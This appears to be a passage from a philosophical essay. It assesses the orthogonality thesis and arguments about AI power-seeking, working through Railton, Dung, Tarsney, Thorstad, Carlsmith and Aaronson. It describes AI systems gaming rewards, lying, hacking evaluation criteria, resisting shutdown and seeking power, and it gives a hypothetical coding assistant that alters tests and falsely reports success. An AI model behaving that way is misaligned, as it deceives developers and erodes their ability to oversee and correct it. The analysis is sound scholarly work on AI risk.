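The philosopher Peter Railton has a more detailed reason to expect intelligence to bring decency. As Dung summarises his view, learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. As evidence, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an AI would normally become responsive to moral considerations as it became intelligent, and removing that responsiveness would damage its other abilities. Dung concedes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it conflicts with the thesis's spirit and would undermine the argument for existential risk.

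Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from caring about morality. The distinction clearly holds for a machine that already wants only paperclips. But Railton's suggestion is about what a system acquires while learning, when its goals may still be forming. If systems usually came to care about others at that stage, paperclip maximizers would be possible but rare.

Addressing that possibility requires facts about how developers make AI systems, and Dung offers some. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding certain results, and they can use almost any reward that isn't too infrequent. Some systems rewarded for points in video games learned to circle forever collecting them instead of playing as intended. This suggests that, at least in games, a system can become highly skilled without acquiring sensible goals. Dung leaves open whether developers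 could use such a wide range of rewards to train a system that can handle complex tasks in the real world. He also says that none of this shows how hard it is to give an advanced AI good goals on purpose.

A second reader might never have thought superintelligence was necessarily benign, but agree with Aaronson that intelligence usually improves goals and put the chance of misalignment at 5%. The possibility claim gives her no reason to change that figure. If she hears the word "orthogonality" and raises her estimate to 20%, she has probably mistaken the possibility claim for the independence claim.

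Aaronson did become more worried, but for other reasons. In 2023 he estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Two years later, he wrote that he still didn't know whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He said recent events and Yudkowsky and Soares's book had nevertheless convinced him that governments should be more cautious.

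### How recent arguments divide the work

Academic arguments about whether AI will seek power now give the thesis a small part or leave it out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, divides the argument for catastrophic risk into three steps:

1. Agents with most final goals would find power useful, so they tend to seek it by default.
2. Before releasing a new agent, developers can't easily be very confident that they have trained this tendency out of it.
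3. An agent with superhuman abilities that wanted power would pose a catastrophic risk.

The orthogonality thesis supports only step 2, and is not enough to establish it. As Tarsney states the thesis, being very capable "doesn't guarantee" that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Step 2 also requires that alignment be difficult, or at least that success be hard to confirm in advance. Tarsney treats that as a separate premise and says it is unclear whether it will turn out to be true.

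His own work is on step 1, where he does use randomly generated goals. An invented example gives the idea. An agent can have either a ticket to Paris or an open ticket that lets it choose between Paris and Rome. We know nothing about its tastes, so we treat it as equally likely to prefer either city. If it prefers Rome, it takes the open ticket. If it prefers Paris, both tickets are equally good and it tosses a coin. The probability that it takes the open ticket is

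> 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Tarsney proves more generally that if one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals will probably choose it. The randomness represents an observer's ignorance, so the figure of 3/4 would no longer apply if we learned that the agent's designers had made it love Paris. Tarsney says he has given no argument for regarding the goals of real AI agents as "randomly generated or anything close to randomly generated".

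Tarsney also proves that we can't rank many options by how much power they give without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose A, because B would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dislikes. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power may predict little in a complicated world where nobody can get much control. It predicts more if an AI has a good chance of nearly absolute power, which almost any agent would find useful.

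Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises an argument that doesn't list orthogonality as a premise at all. Carlsmith's version of it makes six claims about the period to 2070. In summary, they are that:

1. it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
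4. some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
5. this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity;
6. that will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad thinks the main arguments for claims 3 and 4 depend on an assumption he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek certain things, such as power, even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is much stronger than saying power would be useful to them. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

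The word "misaligned" can hide the same gap. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a goal its developers didn't want, so it is misaligned, but it isn't a threat to humanity. Thorstad argues that pessimists have to show that real AIs will be far more misaligned than that. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show this, because it implies only that both kinds of AI are possible, not that either is common.

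Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which most ways of rearranging an agent's values make it avoid being shut down. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those values to the outcomes, and in 18 of them he would prefer one of the crimes to helping her. It doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, because that chance depends on how he came to have his values.

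The modest claim has some use against another of Thorstad's arguments. He says that a superintelligence would need "far less than perfect capacity for moral learning" to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But an AI might reach that conclusion and not care, as Dung's distinction between moral reasoning and motivation makes clear. A defender of the thesis can fairly ask why the AI would act on its conclusion. Thorstad could answer that AIs with reasonably good training usually would. The thesis doesn't give the defender a reply, because Thorstad's answer is about what is likely.

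### Evidence from trained systems

Whether such an AI would usually act on its moral conclusions depends on what training produces, and Thorstad gives a small piece of favourable evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls "far from the best", to suppose that it was superintelligent and had this sole aim, and then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, in which an AI takes an instruction literally and ignores everything else people care about. But it is only one conversation with a model that is now old, and it doesn't show what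 the model would do if it could carry out the plan, since a scheming AI would give the same answer. Better evidence would come from many trials in which a harmful shortcut seemed to be available and the model had no sign that it was being tested.

On the unfavourable side, Aaronson noted in 2025 that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria used to evaluate them. If a coding assistant alters the tests instead of fixing the program, then reports that the program works, its developers learn that training can produce behaviour they didn't want and that they can't always rely on the system's own account of it. That should raise their estimate of how often they will fail to instil the goal they intended. It is weaker evidence that such a failure would be catastrophic, because the assistant may have no goal beyond passing the tests. Researchers could investigate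 this by correcting the tests and watching what the assistant does next. If it then writes working programs and behaves well on unrelated tasks, the problem was probably narrow, but if it cheats wherever nobody is checking, the developers have a much stronger reason to worry.
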